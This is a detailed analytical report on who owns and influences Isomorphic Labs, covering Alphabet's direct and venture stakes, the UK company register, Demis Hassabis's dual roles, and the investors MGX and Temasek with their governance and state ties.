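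A more useful line in the accounts is the cash Alphabet receives when outsiders buy stakes in its consolidated subsidiaries. This should exclude money that GV or CapitalG pays to Isomorphic, because Alphabet removes transactions between its own companies from the group's accounts. The quarterly figures below come from the June report, and the full-year totals come from edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*, a summary of the company's filings.

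| Period | Cash from selling stakes in subsidiaries to outsiders | Rounds in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | $1,154 million | None at Isomorphic |
| January to March 2025 | $400 million | Isomorphic's first round, 31 March |
| April to December 2025 | None | None at Isomorphic |
| January to March 2026 | $3,200 million | Waymo, $16 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $558 million | Isomorphic's Series B, 12 May |

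The entire 2025 total of $400 million arrived in the quarter that ended on the day Isomorphic announced its first round, which raised $600 million. Thrive was the only outside investor in that round. If Thrive paid in 2025, it paid at most $400 million, and Alphabet and GV supplied at least $200 million. The timing makes it likely that the $400 million came from Thrive, but Alphabet does not name the subsidiary that received it.

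Outsiders paid Alphabet's subsidiaries only $558 million in the quarter when Isomorphic announced its $2.1 billion Series B. Even if Isomorphic received all of that money, Thrive, MGX, Temasek and the British fund together had supplied only about 27% of the round by the end of June. Alphabet, GV and CapitalG would then have supplied the other $1.5 billion or so, nearly three-quarters of the total, although Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) called the Series B the company's "second round of outside capital".

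This estimate could be wrong, mainly because of timing. Companies often announce a round before every investor has paid, and foreign state investors may need a government's approval first. Money that arrived after June would not be in the June figures, but Alphabet's third-quarter report should show any such payments. Isomorphic could also have agreed to take the money in instalments, or some outsiders could have bought an instrument that Alphabet records on a different line. If other subsidiaries also sold stakes to outsiders that quarter, the outside share of Isomorphic's round would be below 27%.

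If the estimate is roughly right, Alphabet was the largest investor in what Hassabis called "a massive vote of confidence from a diverse group of top-tier international investors", though the outside investors did commit real money. Thrive would have led the round with less than $558 million, since three other outsiders paid part of that sum. At the two hypothetical valuations used earlier, $558 million would have bought about 6% of Isomorphic (at $10 billion) or 2% (at $30 billion).

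Alphabet would also have been the main buyer of shares in its own subsidiary. Like any existing shareholder, it still gained from a high price as long as its share of the company was larger than its share of the new money. Thrive and the state investors had the opposite interest, so their acceptance of the price is more informative than Alphabet's.

### Counting the three stakes together

Alphabet's economic ownership of Isomorphic includes all three stakes. If Isomorphic's value doubles, Alphabet gains on the shares it holds directly and on those that GV and CapitalG hold for it, minus whatever profit the two firms' partners keep. Listing the stakes separately would make Alphabet's stake look smaller than it is.

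In an ordinary shareholder vote, GV and CapitalG presumably vote the same way as Alphabet, because it funds them. A shareholders' agreement could require GV to use its own judgement, but there is no public sign of such a requirement. Even if GV voted independently, Alphabet's direct holding is probably large enough to win without it.

Combining the stakes could weaken the protection that vetoes give outside investors. In the invented firm, the lead investor held 60% of the preferred shares. If that investor had been the parent's own venture arm, and consent required a simple majority of the preferred shares, the parent could have approved its own proposals on behalf of the investors the veto was meant to protect.

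Something similar could have happened at Isomorphic if Alphabet's three channels bought most of the Series B on the same terms as everyone else. Thrive's lawyers would have seen this risk. Investors usually guard against it by excluding shares held by the parent and its affiliates from the count, or by requiring the consent of the lead investor by name. It is not known whether Isomorphic's contracts include either protection, but having one would matter more to the outside investors' position than an extra percentage point of ownership.

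### What the UK register shows

British companies must file basic information, including their directors, accounts and new share issues, with Companies House, the official register. Isomorphic Labs Limited, company number 13223825, has been on the register since 24 February 2021, a little over eight months before Alphabet announced the business.

Companies House's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, in a copy from November 2025, lists two directors, both in office since the company's first day. Kenneth Yi is an attorney with an address at Alphabet's headquarters in California, and Valentine Bohan is a business executive at Google's address in Dublin. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a commercial copy of the register data from December 2025, also links Yi to DeepMind Holdings and Bohan to Fitbit, both Google businesses. The two directors appear to handle formalities for several companies in the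 group.

The list does not include Hassabis, Max Jaderberg or anyone from Thrive, although Thrive had invested about eight months earlier. Either Thrive did not get a seat on this board, or the board that matters belongs to another company.

Endole also lists Alphabet Inc. as the only "person with significant control". Under UK company law, this is a person, or in some cases a company, with more than 25% of the shares or votes, the right to appoint most of the directors, or significant influence or control in some other way. The official register normally gives the size of a holding as a band (above 25% and up to 50%, above 50% and below 75%, or 75% and above). Endole's summary omits Alphabet's band, so it shows that Alphabet had control in the legal sense but not how much of the company it owned.

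#### One shareholder, or none

Endole's summary also lists only one shareholder, although Thrive and GV had invested by then. That figure may be out of date. Companies list their shareholders in a yearly confirmation statement, and the latest one available to Endole was dated 23 February 2025, five weeks before the first round. Isomorphic Labs Limited reported new share issues on 31 March and 31 August 2025, but such notices give the number and class of the new shares without naming the buyers.

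Another data vendor, CorpSignals, reported "no owners" in its May 2026 *Isomorphic Labs Limited* and explained that no shareholder held as much as 25%. That would mean Alphabet had lost its majority, which conflicts with Endole's data and Alphabet's own annual report. The explanation deserves little weight because it reads like a standard sentence that the vendor's software inserts whenever it finds no owner's name.

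The official confirmation statement of 23 February 2026 could settle the matter. CorpSignals lists it as four pages long and "with updates", but does not reproduce its shareholder information. The accounts for 2025, which were due by 30 September 2026, should also name the company's immediate parent. Without the contents of either document, the conflict between the vendors remains unresolved.

### Which company sold the shares

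Another possibility is that Endole's count was right. Thrive and the others may have bought shares in a holding company that owns Isomorphic Labs Limited, in which case the British company would still have a single shareholder.

Isomorphic's press release and the announcement by Wilson Sonsini, its law firm, refer only to "Isomorphic Labs", which could mean either company. Some evidence points to the British company. It issued new shares on 31 March 2025, the day of the first announcement. Preqin's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a page from an investment data firm, names it as the company that raised the Series B, although data firms often attach a funding round to whichever company they have on file. The British company also owns intellectual property. IPqwery's *Isomorphic Labs Limited* lists 59 patent and trademark records in its name, including a 2026 trademark for the Isomorphic Labs Drug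 Design Engine.

The evidence for a holding company is somewhat stronger. Isomorphic Labs Limited also issued shares in September 2024, before it had any outside investors, and in August 2025, when Alphabet's accounts show no outside money coming into any subsidiary. Those two issues were most likely transfers of cash within the group. The company's net assets rose from £12 million to £123 million during 2024, which is consistent with a parent funding its subsidiary by buying more of its shares. The issue of 31 March 2025 could also have been an internal transfer, with a holding company collecting the investors' money and passing some of it to Isomorphic Labs Limited.

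The best clue is that Isomorphic Labs seems not to have filed new articles of association. A British company normally sets out the rights of preferred shares in its articles, which it must file publicly. Endole's list of filings from October 2023 to September 2025 includes items as minor as a change of postcode, but no new articles. A venture firm paying up to $400 million is unlikely to have accepted the old constitution of a wholly owned subsidiary. The board also stayed the same, which suggests the same conclusion.

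None of this proves that a holding company exists, and no public document names one. If there is one, it is probably outside Britain, because UK rules would normally require the register to show a British holding company as the controller instead of Alphabet. If the holding company is private and foreign, the register shows whoever has a majority stake in it, so Alphabet's entry in December 2025 would mean that it still had a majority stake in the holding company.

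Which company sold the shares affects how easily outsiders can find out who controls Isomorphic. If the British company sold them, its shareholder list and the rights attached to each class of shares should eventually appear on a public website. If the seller was a Delaware company, for instance, the shareholder list could stay private until a stock market listing.

The description of Isomorphic Labs' ownership in its legal notices has changed too. An undated version of its *Cookie Policy*, with an office address that the company left in October 2023, calls it a "wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet Inc." By November 2025, its *Cookie Notice* (2025) called it "an Alphabet, Inc. company and an affiliate of Google, LLC". The new wording would be accurate whether outsiders owned shares in the British company or in one above it, so it doesn't show which is the case.

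### Hassabis's two jobs

Alphabet has influence over Isomorphic through Hassabis as well as through its shares. He was chief executive of both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind when Isomorphic raised the Series B. In August 2026 he handed over the daily running of DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

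Hassabis no longer has to run one of the world's largest AI laboratories as well as Isomorphic, which outside investors could see as good news, but he did not say that he would spend the extra time on Isomorphic. In his memo to staff, he said he wanted to "focus on the big picture" at a time when he felt that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was close.

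The change also ties him more closely to Alphabet, Isomorphic's main shareholder. He ran a sister business before August and now has a title at the parent. When Isomorphic negotiates with Alphabet over a licence, a computing bill or the terms of a separation, its chief executive has a position on the other side. Companies can manage such conflicts by having independent directors approve the deal, but Isomorphic has not published whether it has independent directors. It is also not public how Alphabet and Isomorphic divide his pay or whether he owns Isomorphic shares, which would help show where his interests lie.

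Alphabet's power over Hassabis has limits. He shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, and investors in all three rounds were partly paying for his involvement. Alphabet and the other shareholders would have a lot to lose if he left, which gives him influence that doesn't depend on owning shares.

### AlphaFold and Google's computers

Isomorphic and DeepMind work closely together but belong to different branches of Alphabet. In its 2024 accounts, DeepMind names Google LLC as an intermediate parent, whereas Isomorphic calls itself an affiliate of Google. Any right Isomorphic has to DeepMind's technology must therefore come from a contract between two Alphabet companies, whose terms are not public.

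Such contracts are routine for DeepMind, which earned £1,325 million in 2024 by doing research and development for other companies in the group. Its accounts do not show how much of this came from Isomorphic, if any. The patents and trademarks in Isomorphic's name suggest that it owns at least part of what it has built since 2021. An investor would want to know whether IsoDDE still depends on DeepMind code or patents, whether DeepMind could license the same technology to a competitor, and whether the licence would survive if Alphabet sold its stake. A licence that ended with such a sale would give Alphabet strong influence over Isomorphic even if its shareholding were small.

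Computing also ties Isomorphic to Alphabet. In remarks Alphabet published in March 2026, its chief financial officer described the group's AI infrastructure and research as a foundation "across the Alphabet business", and named Isomorphic among the businesses that rest on it. Training large models takes many specialised chips, which have been scarce. Google designs its own, and access to them is an advantage over a start-up that has to wait for capacity.

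It also means that Isomorphic buys computing, an essential input, from its owner or receives it on terms the owner sets. If it pays Google for computing, some of the money from Thrive and the state investors goes back to Alphabet as revenue. That could still be a good deal for those investors if the price is fair, but the public can't check because Alphabet's published accounts leave out payments between group companies. The outside investors may have negotiated a right to see or approve such contracts, a common protection for minority shareholders.

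### Why Alphabet invested, and whether it might let go

Porat's public reasons for investing were general. She said in the Series B release that Isomorphic had "already made extraordinary progress", that Alphabet was excited by the "early promise" of its technology, and that the money would bring treatments to market faster. Like Kushner's statement for Thrive, this was written for publicity. She gave reasons Alphabet might want to fund Isomorphic but didn't say why it wanted other investors to join.

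Alphabet could easily have paid for the whole Series B, even though it had expensive plans elsewhere. It spent $81 billion on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and in the second quarter it raised about $49 billion by issuing new shares. A few hundred million dollars from outsiders makes no real difference at that scale, so saving cash is a weak explanation for the Series B. Outside investors do help set a credible price for Isomorphic, which Alphabet cannot do alone for its own subsidiary, and a credible price makes Isomorphic's shares more useful for paying staff. State investors can also bring connections in their home countries.

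Having outside shareholders, a negotiated price and its own contracts would also make it easier for Isomorphic to separate from Alphabet than if it were a wholly owned subsidiary. Hassabis told Bloomberg in May that a full split at some point was "definitely one of the options", in remarks relayed by Quartz. Journalists call Isomorphic a DeepMind "spin-off" or "spinout" because it came out of DeepMind's research, but it has never left Alphabet. Hassabis gave no date or conditions for a split, and his remarks don't establish that Alphabet intends one. The decision would belong mainly to Alphabet, which bought more shares in May and again in November.

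Alphabet's pending deal to give up control of GFiber, its internet service business, shows how such a change can appear in its accounts. In March 2026, Alphabet agreed to move GFiber into a new company in return for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2 billion loan note and 49.99% of the shares. Once the deal closes, Alphabet expects to stop consolidating GFiber because it will no longer direct the business. The same stake in a British company would still put Alphabet on the UK register as a person with significant control, because the threshold there is 25%. If Alphabet ever gives up control of Isomorphic, its American accounts could therefore show the change years before its name is removed from the British register.

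## MGX: Abu Dhabi's AI investment company

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the four outside investors in the Series B. Alphabet's accounts suggest that the four together had paid at most $558 million towards the round by the end of June 2026. The next day, MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, so the Isomorphic stake was probably a small purchase for it. The stake was also MGX's first investment in drug discovery. MGX's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

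### Who owns and runs MGX

Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology announced MGX in March 2024, seven weeks after the UAE's president set it up. The council named Mubadala and G42 as MGX's "foundational partners", according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the Abu Dhabi government, manages about $330 billion. G42 is a private company that runs data centres and builds AI systems for governments and businesses.

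The exact split between the two partners is harder to establish. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an anonymous online dossier, cites a July 2025 filing by MGX with the US financial regulator. The filing lists Mubadala's and G42's stakes in MGX's holding company as each between 50% and 75%, which is possible only if each owns exactly half. The dossier is a weak source because it surrounds such records with speculation about hidden political networks, but an equal split would fit what Abu Dhabi announced in 2024. If the split is right, the government owns half of MGX through Mubadala, and G42, a private company with close links to the ruling family, owns the other half.

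Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs both MGX and G42, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, national security adviser and a brother of the president. The vice-chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs Mubadala. MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, previously ran Mubadala's direct investments, according to Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala, G42 launch technology investment company MGX*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting* lists the other directors as Peng Xiao, who runs G42; Martin Edelman, G42's chief lawyer; and Jassem Al Zaabi, who heads Abu Dhabi's finance department. These directors all come from the government or MGX's two founding partners, Mubadala and G42, and none of the other six Series B investors has a board closer to a foreign government.

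### An asset manager with a state behind it

Bloomberg counted MGX among the sovereign wealth funds that joined the Series B, but the label only partly fits. A classic sovereign wealth fund invests only a state's own savings, often from oil, while MGX also invests for outside clients. Its first fund raised money from sovereign funds in the region, pension funds elsewhere and other large institutions, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Abu Dhabi had always invested its own capital abroad and had never raised outside money on this scale.

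MGX had aimed for $45 billion. Investors have promised $49 billion, but they may not have paid all of it yet. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) found the same ambiguity in a larger figure from Abu Dhabi's financial centre, which described $100 billion of AI capital as both "held" and "deployed". It is also unclear how much of the fund came from Abu Dhabi itself. In a statement that Reddy quotes in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, MGX said the fund had already invested in 14 companies and was meant to give investors access to "differentiated and restricted opportunities" in AI. MGX's long-term target is to manage more than $100 billion and invest up to $10 billion a year.

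Supporters of sovereign funds usually argue that they are patient investors, because a government can hold shares for decades. A fund with limited partners normally has to sell its holdings and return the cash after about ten years, which gives MGX more reason to want Isomorphic to be listed on a stock market or sold. But managers who owe pension funds a return have less freedom to use a stake for politics. MGX has not said whether it bought the Isomorphic shares with the first fund or with other money. If it used the fund, most of the profit would go to the limited partners, while MGX would decide how to vote and when to sell.

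### What else MGX owns

MGX's largest investments are in the companies that build general-purpose AI models and in the data centres those models run on. The table draws mainly on *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026), with dates from *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026). Further details come from *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round* (Combs, 2026), *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026), and the list of deals on the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *MGX* page.

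| Company | Business | MGX's known investments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models, including ChatGPT | Co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026, its fifth follow-on investment |
| Anthropic | AI models, including Claude | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round in May, bought more at the November stock market listing |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | AI models, rockets, computing | Joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026 |
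| Databricks | Data and AI software | Co-led a $5 billion round in August 2026 |
| Aligned Data Centers | American data centres | Bought the company with BlackRock and others at a value of $40 billion including debt; the group committed $5 billion more in July 2026 |
| Campus AI | French data centres | Plans up to 3 gigawatts of capacity with Bpifrance and Mistral |
| Altera | Programmable chips | Joined the investment firm Silver Lake in buying 51% |
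| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Joined the $2.1 billion and $5 billion rounds of 2026 |

These sums are totals for whole rounds or purchases, and MGX's own share is mostly unpublished. One exception is the $2 billion it invested in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists Binance among the first fund's holdings, along with TikTok and two data-centre companies, Khazna and Vantage.

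Anthropic has been MGX's most profitable publicly traded holding. An MGX spokesperson put its paper gain at about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November. That would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic holders, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). A gain of that size requires at least 206 million shares, so when the price fell to $88.91 the next day, MGX lost at least $1.7 billion of it, nearly as much as Isomorphic raised in its Series B.

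### Why a drug company

MGX's board discussed the Isomorphic investment at a meeting in May 2026. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), a state news agency report carried by Sharjah 24, calls the investment MGX's "first foray" into AI drug discovery. It places both Isomorphic and OpenAI under a strategy of backing AI platforms that deliver "meaningful advances in human health and productivity" and make money in the long term. This is the only reason on record for the investment, and it could apply to almost any AI company. Isomorphic Labs quoted nobody from MGX when it announced the round.

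Isomorphic is therefore in an unusual industry for MGX, but it is a typical MGX investment in other ways. MGX often invests in large rounds at well-known AI companies, and it tends to buy more shares later. Its spokesperson said that buying Anthropic shares in several rounds had helped to keep the average price attractive, and the second Isomorphic purchase in November fits that pattern. MGX may also have been attracted by Isomorphic's link to Google DeepMind, though this is an inference. By May 2026 MGX had stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it could not buy shares in DeepMind, which Alphabet wholly owns. Isomorphic was about as close as a private investor could get to DeepMind's research, and its shares were a "restricted" opportunity.

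Abu Dhabi also has a health industry that could use Isomorphic's technology. G42 and Mubadala combined their health businesses in 2023 to form M42, which runs hospitals and sequences DNA for a national genome programme. Genetic data from a large population can help researchers choose which proteins a drug should target, so M42 would be a natural partner for Isomorphic. Neither company has announced a partnership, and Isomorphic has no office in the Gulf.

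The emirate has, however, worked with a competitor, Insilico Medicine, which also designs drugs with AI. Insilico has announced a molecule named ISM0387, which it calls the first preclinical drug candidate from the UAE. The Abu Dhabi Investment Office and the emirate's health department supported the project, much of which took place locally. This shows that Abu Dhabi wants a drug-discovery industry at home, but MGX could have invested in Isomorphic for the return alone.

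### The arguments over Gulf state money

Critics of Gulf investment in AI worry most about influence. A shareholder with a few percent has little voting power, but a company that expects to need more money from that shareholder has a reason to keep it happy. Isomorphic has raised three rounds and has no drug on the market, so it looks exposed to this kind of pressure.

Alphabet could easily afford to replace MGX's contribution to Isomorphic, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would find it much harder to replace MGX's money. Alphabet already knew Mubadala, one of MGX's founders, as an investor in its subsidiary Waymo.

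#### Technology and health data

Another worry is that a state investor could obtain confidential technology such as IsoDDE, but owning shares does not give it a copy. Investors' usual information rights cover accounts, budgets and perhaps a visit to the company. Access to models or research data would need a separate agreement. Isomorphic has a further reason to limit its disclosures because MGX holds three stakes in competing model developers and Isomorphic's chief executive is also Alphabet's chief scientist.

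Health data is a limited risk for now because Isomorphic trains on protein structures and chemical measurements and has no trial patients yet. It will hold sensitive medical records once trials begin, but privacy law in Britain and the European Union would restrict handing them to a shareholder. The risk would rise if Isomorphic signed a contract with M42 or another Emirati health body, because data would then move between the companies as part of normal business.

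Concern about data in this case comes partly from the history of G42, which helped create MGX and has the same chairman. Press reports identified G42 as the only registered shareholder of ToTok, a messaging app that American officials described in 2019 as a surveillance tool for the Emirati government. ToTok's makers denied this.

#### China

American officials also worried for years that G42, which had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, could pass technology to China. Under American pressure, G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April. Mubadala's chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, still co-chairs a fund that the Emirati and Chinese governments started in 2015 with $10 billion.

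Microsoft's investment is good evidence that a large American company thought it could manage the risk, though Microsoft also stood to gain a lot of business in the Gulf. The joint fund shows that the UAE invests with both powers. No public evidence connects MGX's stake in Isomorphic with China, and a few percent of the shares would be an inefficient way to obtain drug-design software. The more realistic danger is that relations between the UAE and Western governments worsen, leaving Isomorphic with an awkward shareholder it can't easily remove.

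#### Politics and private business

The concern about MGX's leaders has the most evidence. In March 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, and the parties settled the deal in a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, which President Trump's family partly owns. Two months earlier, an investment vehicle linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Ithildin collects the press reports on both deals and a letter in which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley asked MGX whether anyone close to Trump had influenced the choice of currency. At the time, the UAE was seeking American permission to buy advanced AI chips. World Liberty has denied that the deals affected policy.

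Although none of this concerns Isomorphic directly, it shows that Sheikh Tahnoon's public duties and business interests overlap, so outsiders can't always tell whether an investment is commercial, diplomatic or both.

MGX's defenders point out that governments have reviewed it and allowed it to invest. Their best example is TikTok, whose Chinese parent, ByteDance, was forced by the American government to give up control of the American business because of fears about foreign influence. In December 2025 the government approved a sale in which MGX, Oracle and Silver Lake each took about 15%, so it accepted an Emirati state investor in a deal meant to solve a security problem. The approval is less reassuring because the president's family had financial ties to MGX's chairman. Britain also screens foreign investors under its own rules and isn't bound by American approvals.

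MGX takes board seats when its stake is large enough to justify one, so the common defence that it only holds minority stakes and stays out of management also needs qualifying. Its chief strategy and safety officer, David Scott, joined the seven-member board of TikTok's American business in January 2026. However, a director does not run a company day to day, and there are no reports of MGX running any of the AI developers it has backed.

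### What MGX got at Anthropic

The contracts between MGX and Isomorphic are private, so the best available guide is Anthropic, another company in which MGX invested. Anthropic had to publish its voting arrangements in a prospectus, the document a company issues before it sells shares to the public.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's share classes. The public bought Class A shares, which together have 49.9% of the vote on general matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which has the other 50.1% and no right to profits. This means nobody can outvote the founders, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) also noted. Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, but they hold Class N shares.

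The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, elects the other four.

MGX bought some of its shares in the public offering, so it presumably has some Class A votes. The class of its older shares is unclear, but this makes little practical difference because the founders win any general vote even if every other shareholder opposes them.

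MGX has no board seat of its own under these rules. The trust fills four seats and the founders' majority can fill the other three, leaving none for outside investors. Someone friendly to MGX could become a director only if the founders or the trustees chose them.

There is no public record of MGX's information rights. An investor that co-leads a $30 billion round would normally receive regular accounts and budgets while the company is private. These rights usually end when the company lists its shares, because it must then publish its accounts.

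Suppliers can also gain influence over an AI company through their contracts with it. Google, one of Anthropic's suppliers, had agreed to provide it with $20 billion of further financing under certain conditions, and contracts with other suppliers cover late rent and the delivery of chips. Zinner points out that these contracts give the suppliers rights that their shares don't, although there is no evidence that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. MGX owns data centres and could gain influence over an AI company in the same way. At Isomorphic, however, the supplier in that position is Google, which belongs to Isomorphic's main shareholder.

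### How far the Anthropic case applies

MGX's investment in Anthropic shows that it will put billions into a company it cannot control. At Isomorphic, Alphabet's stake probably keeps MGX from gaining control, as the founders' share and the trust do at Anthropic.

MGX's bargaining position was weaker at Isomorphic. It co-led Anthropic's February round with several other investors and could help set the terms, whereas Thrive negotiated Isomorphic's Series B and MGX joined it. If the four outside investors paid as little as Alphabet's accounts suggest, and no large payment arrived later, MGX also held far less than the 15% that came with a board seat at TikTok.

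The comparison is much less useful for vetoes. The prospectus describes Anthropic as a listed company, and preferred shares in a private company normally convert into ordinary shares at a listing and lose their special rights. MGX may have shared vetoes over a sale or a new class of stock at Anthropic before November 2026, and it may have the same rights at Isomorphic now. The trust's right to elect four directors dates from February, the month of the $30 billion round. MGX therefore accepted a board that outside shareholders could not control even while Anthropic was private, but public accounts of the deal do not list the decisions that needed the investors' consent at that time.

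MGX could also have a side letter, a private agreement between a company and a single investor. State investors often ask for one to cover matters such as tax, reporting or immunity from lawsuits. It can also give the investor the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. An observer would not appear among the directors on the British register.

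## Temasek: Singapore's state-owned investor

Bloomberg counted Temasek, like MGX, among the "sovereign wealth funds" in the Series B. Temasek is fifty years older than MGX and wholly owned by Singapore's government, but it has more formal barriers between that government and its investment decisions.

### What Temasek is

Temasek began in June 1974 as a holding company for businesses based in Singapore. Its only shareholder is Singapore's Minister for Finance, an office that the law treats as a permanent body, so the shares stay with the state when the minister changes. Temasek (2026) says in its annual review that it owns its investments outright and does not manage the country's pension savings or foreign exchange reserves. A separate company, GIC, manages the government's own reserves.

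Temasek (2026) reported in its results press release that its portfolio was worth S$518 billion (US$401 billion) at the end of March 2026, about twice its value a decade earlier. The whole Series B would have been half a percent of that. Even if Temasek had supplied all the $558 million that outside investors had paid by the end of June, Isomorphic would have been about 0.14% of its portfolio.

### How far the government is involved

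The finance minister can appoint, reappoint or remove Temasek's directors only if Singapore's President agrees. The board chooses the chief executive, also with the President's agreement. The President decides independently of the cabinet, an arrangement Singaporeans call the "second key".

Temasek's board needs the President's approval to draw on past reserves, which are those the company accumulated before the current government's term. A fall in an investment's value does not count as a draw, nor does a loss on a sale at a fair price. The President has no role in approving individual investments such as the one in Isomorphic.

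Temasek describes itself as "not state-directed". It says that neither the President nor the government takes part in its investment decisions, except to protect past reserves, and that no government has a nominee on its board. In March 2026 the board had eleven members, mostly business people from outside the company. The chief executive was the only member with a management job.

There are serious reasons to question how much distance this creates. The minister can replace the board, and so may not need to give it instructions. The board and senior managers also meet the finance minister and officials every year to review investment strategy and performance. The government has a direct interest in the results because it can spend up to half of the long-term real returns it expects from Temasek, GIC and the central bank.

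Temasek's leaders have also had close ties to the government. Teo Chee Hean, who became chairman in October 2025, had been a senior cabinet minister responsible for national security until earlier that year. Ho Ching ran Temasek from 2004 to 2021, and her husband, Lee Hsien Loong, was prime minister for nearly all of that time. These ties make the claim that Temasek is independent hard for an outsider to check, though they don't prove that ministers chose investments.

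In Singapore, Temasek's commercial interests often align with government policy. Temasek put new money into Singapore Airlines in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most flying. Any owner of half an airline might have done that for commercial reasons alone, but the government would surely have wanted it too. Temasek and the government also set up the Anchor Fund, which backs companies that plan to list their shares in Singapore. The government's role makes it hard to see the fund as purely commercial.

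The doubts matter less for a drug company in London than for Singapore's national airline, where the government's interest is obvious. It has no interest in which cancer protein Isomorphic targets. Its most plausible policy motive would be to attract research or clinical trials to Singapore, and Temasek's other biotech investments give some idea of how that would work.

### Hospitals, drug companies and AI

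Temasek's largest health investments are in established businesses. In April 2023 it raised its stake in Manipal, an Indian hospital chain, from 18% to a majority. Manipal has since grown from about 30 hospitals to 50 and filed for a stock market listing in March 2026. In February 2026 Temasek sold control of GHX, an American company that runs supply networks for hospitals, but kept a smaller stake. Its Chinese holdings include the drug developers BeOne Medicines (formerly BeiGene) and Innovent, as well as WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics, which do research and manufacturing for drug companies.

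Temasek had also backed AI drug design before Isomorphic. When Insilico Medicine listed in Hong Kong in December 2025, Temasek was one of fifteen cornerstone investors, which commit to buying a fixed amount of stock before a listing opens to everyone else. Cooley's *Insilico Medicine Announces HK$2.28 Billion IPO* (2025) puts their combined purchase at $115 million. Pandaily's *AI Drug Discovery Pioneer InSilico Medicine Launches Hong Kong IPO* puts Temasek's part at $15 million, which was a little under 1% of the company at the offer price. So unless it had already sold those shares, Temasek, like Thrive, owned part of an Isomorphic competitor when it joined the Series B. But Insilico must now publish its accounts, and a holder of under 1% is unlikely to learn much that other investors don't.

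Temasek mostly leaves younger biotech companies to ClavystBio, a venture investor it set up. ClavystBio invested in Engine Biosciences, which uses machine learning to work out which genes act together in a disease. Founder Lodge, an online directory, dates Engine's $27 million round to November 2023. It also lists ClavystBio deals with Callio Therapeutics, in a $187 million round in March 2025, and Allay Therapeutics, in a $57.5 million round that June. The directory is a weak source, and its figures are for whole rounds, so ClavystBio itself invested less.

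The Engine deal had links to Singapore. The Bio Startups names three other investors with Singaporean ties, including the investment arm of Enterprise Singapore, a government agency. ClavystBio's head of therapeutics also joined Engine's board. If Temasek had invested in Isomorphic mainly to build Singapore's drug industry, one might expect similar links, such as a local partner, a research site or a second Singaporean investor.

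About 6% of Temasek's portfolio, or about S$31 billion, was in AI-related investments in March 2026, excluding its Singapore-based companies. It wants to raise that share to 10–15% by March 2031. If its portfolio stayed the same size, its AI investments would have to grow by S$21 billion to S$47 billion, though part of that growth could come from those investments rising in value.

In the year to March 2026, Temasek invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and bought more shares in the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. It has not published how much it invested in the three model developers, but its stake in OpenAI is below 1%. It also invested in CuspAI, which uses machine learning to search for new materials, and PhysicsX, which simulates engineering designs.

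### Where Isomorphic fits

CuspAI and PhysicsX are the closest matches to Isomorphic, because all three apply AI to slow and expensive technical research. Temasek said it backed CuspAI and PhysicsX because they could shorten research and development, and because their proprietary data and scientific expertise would be hard for competitors to copy. An investor could make much the same case for IsoDDE. Isomorphic also falls under "Longer Lifespans", one of four long-term trends that guide Temasek's global investments. The others are digitisation, sustainable living and changes in what people consume.

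This is an inference from what Temasek buys, because Temasek does not appear to have given a public reason for its Isomorphic stake. Isomorphic Labs' May release quoted nobody from Temasek. Temasek's review, published two months later, does not mention Isomorphic in its account of global investments, though it does include a deal made after March 2026 with the optical equipment maker TeraHop. Temasek may have considered the Isomorphic purchase too small to mention.

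The investment has no public link to Singapore's drug research or clinical-trial sector, and none of Isomorphic's three offices is in Asia. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced plans to work with more partners on the biology of disease and to build "global infrastructure" for AI-led bioengineering. Some of that work could go to Singapore, but the company has not announced any such plan.

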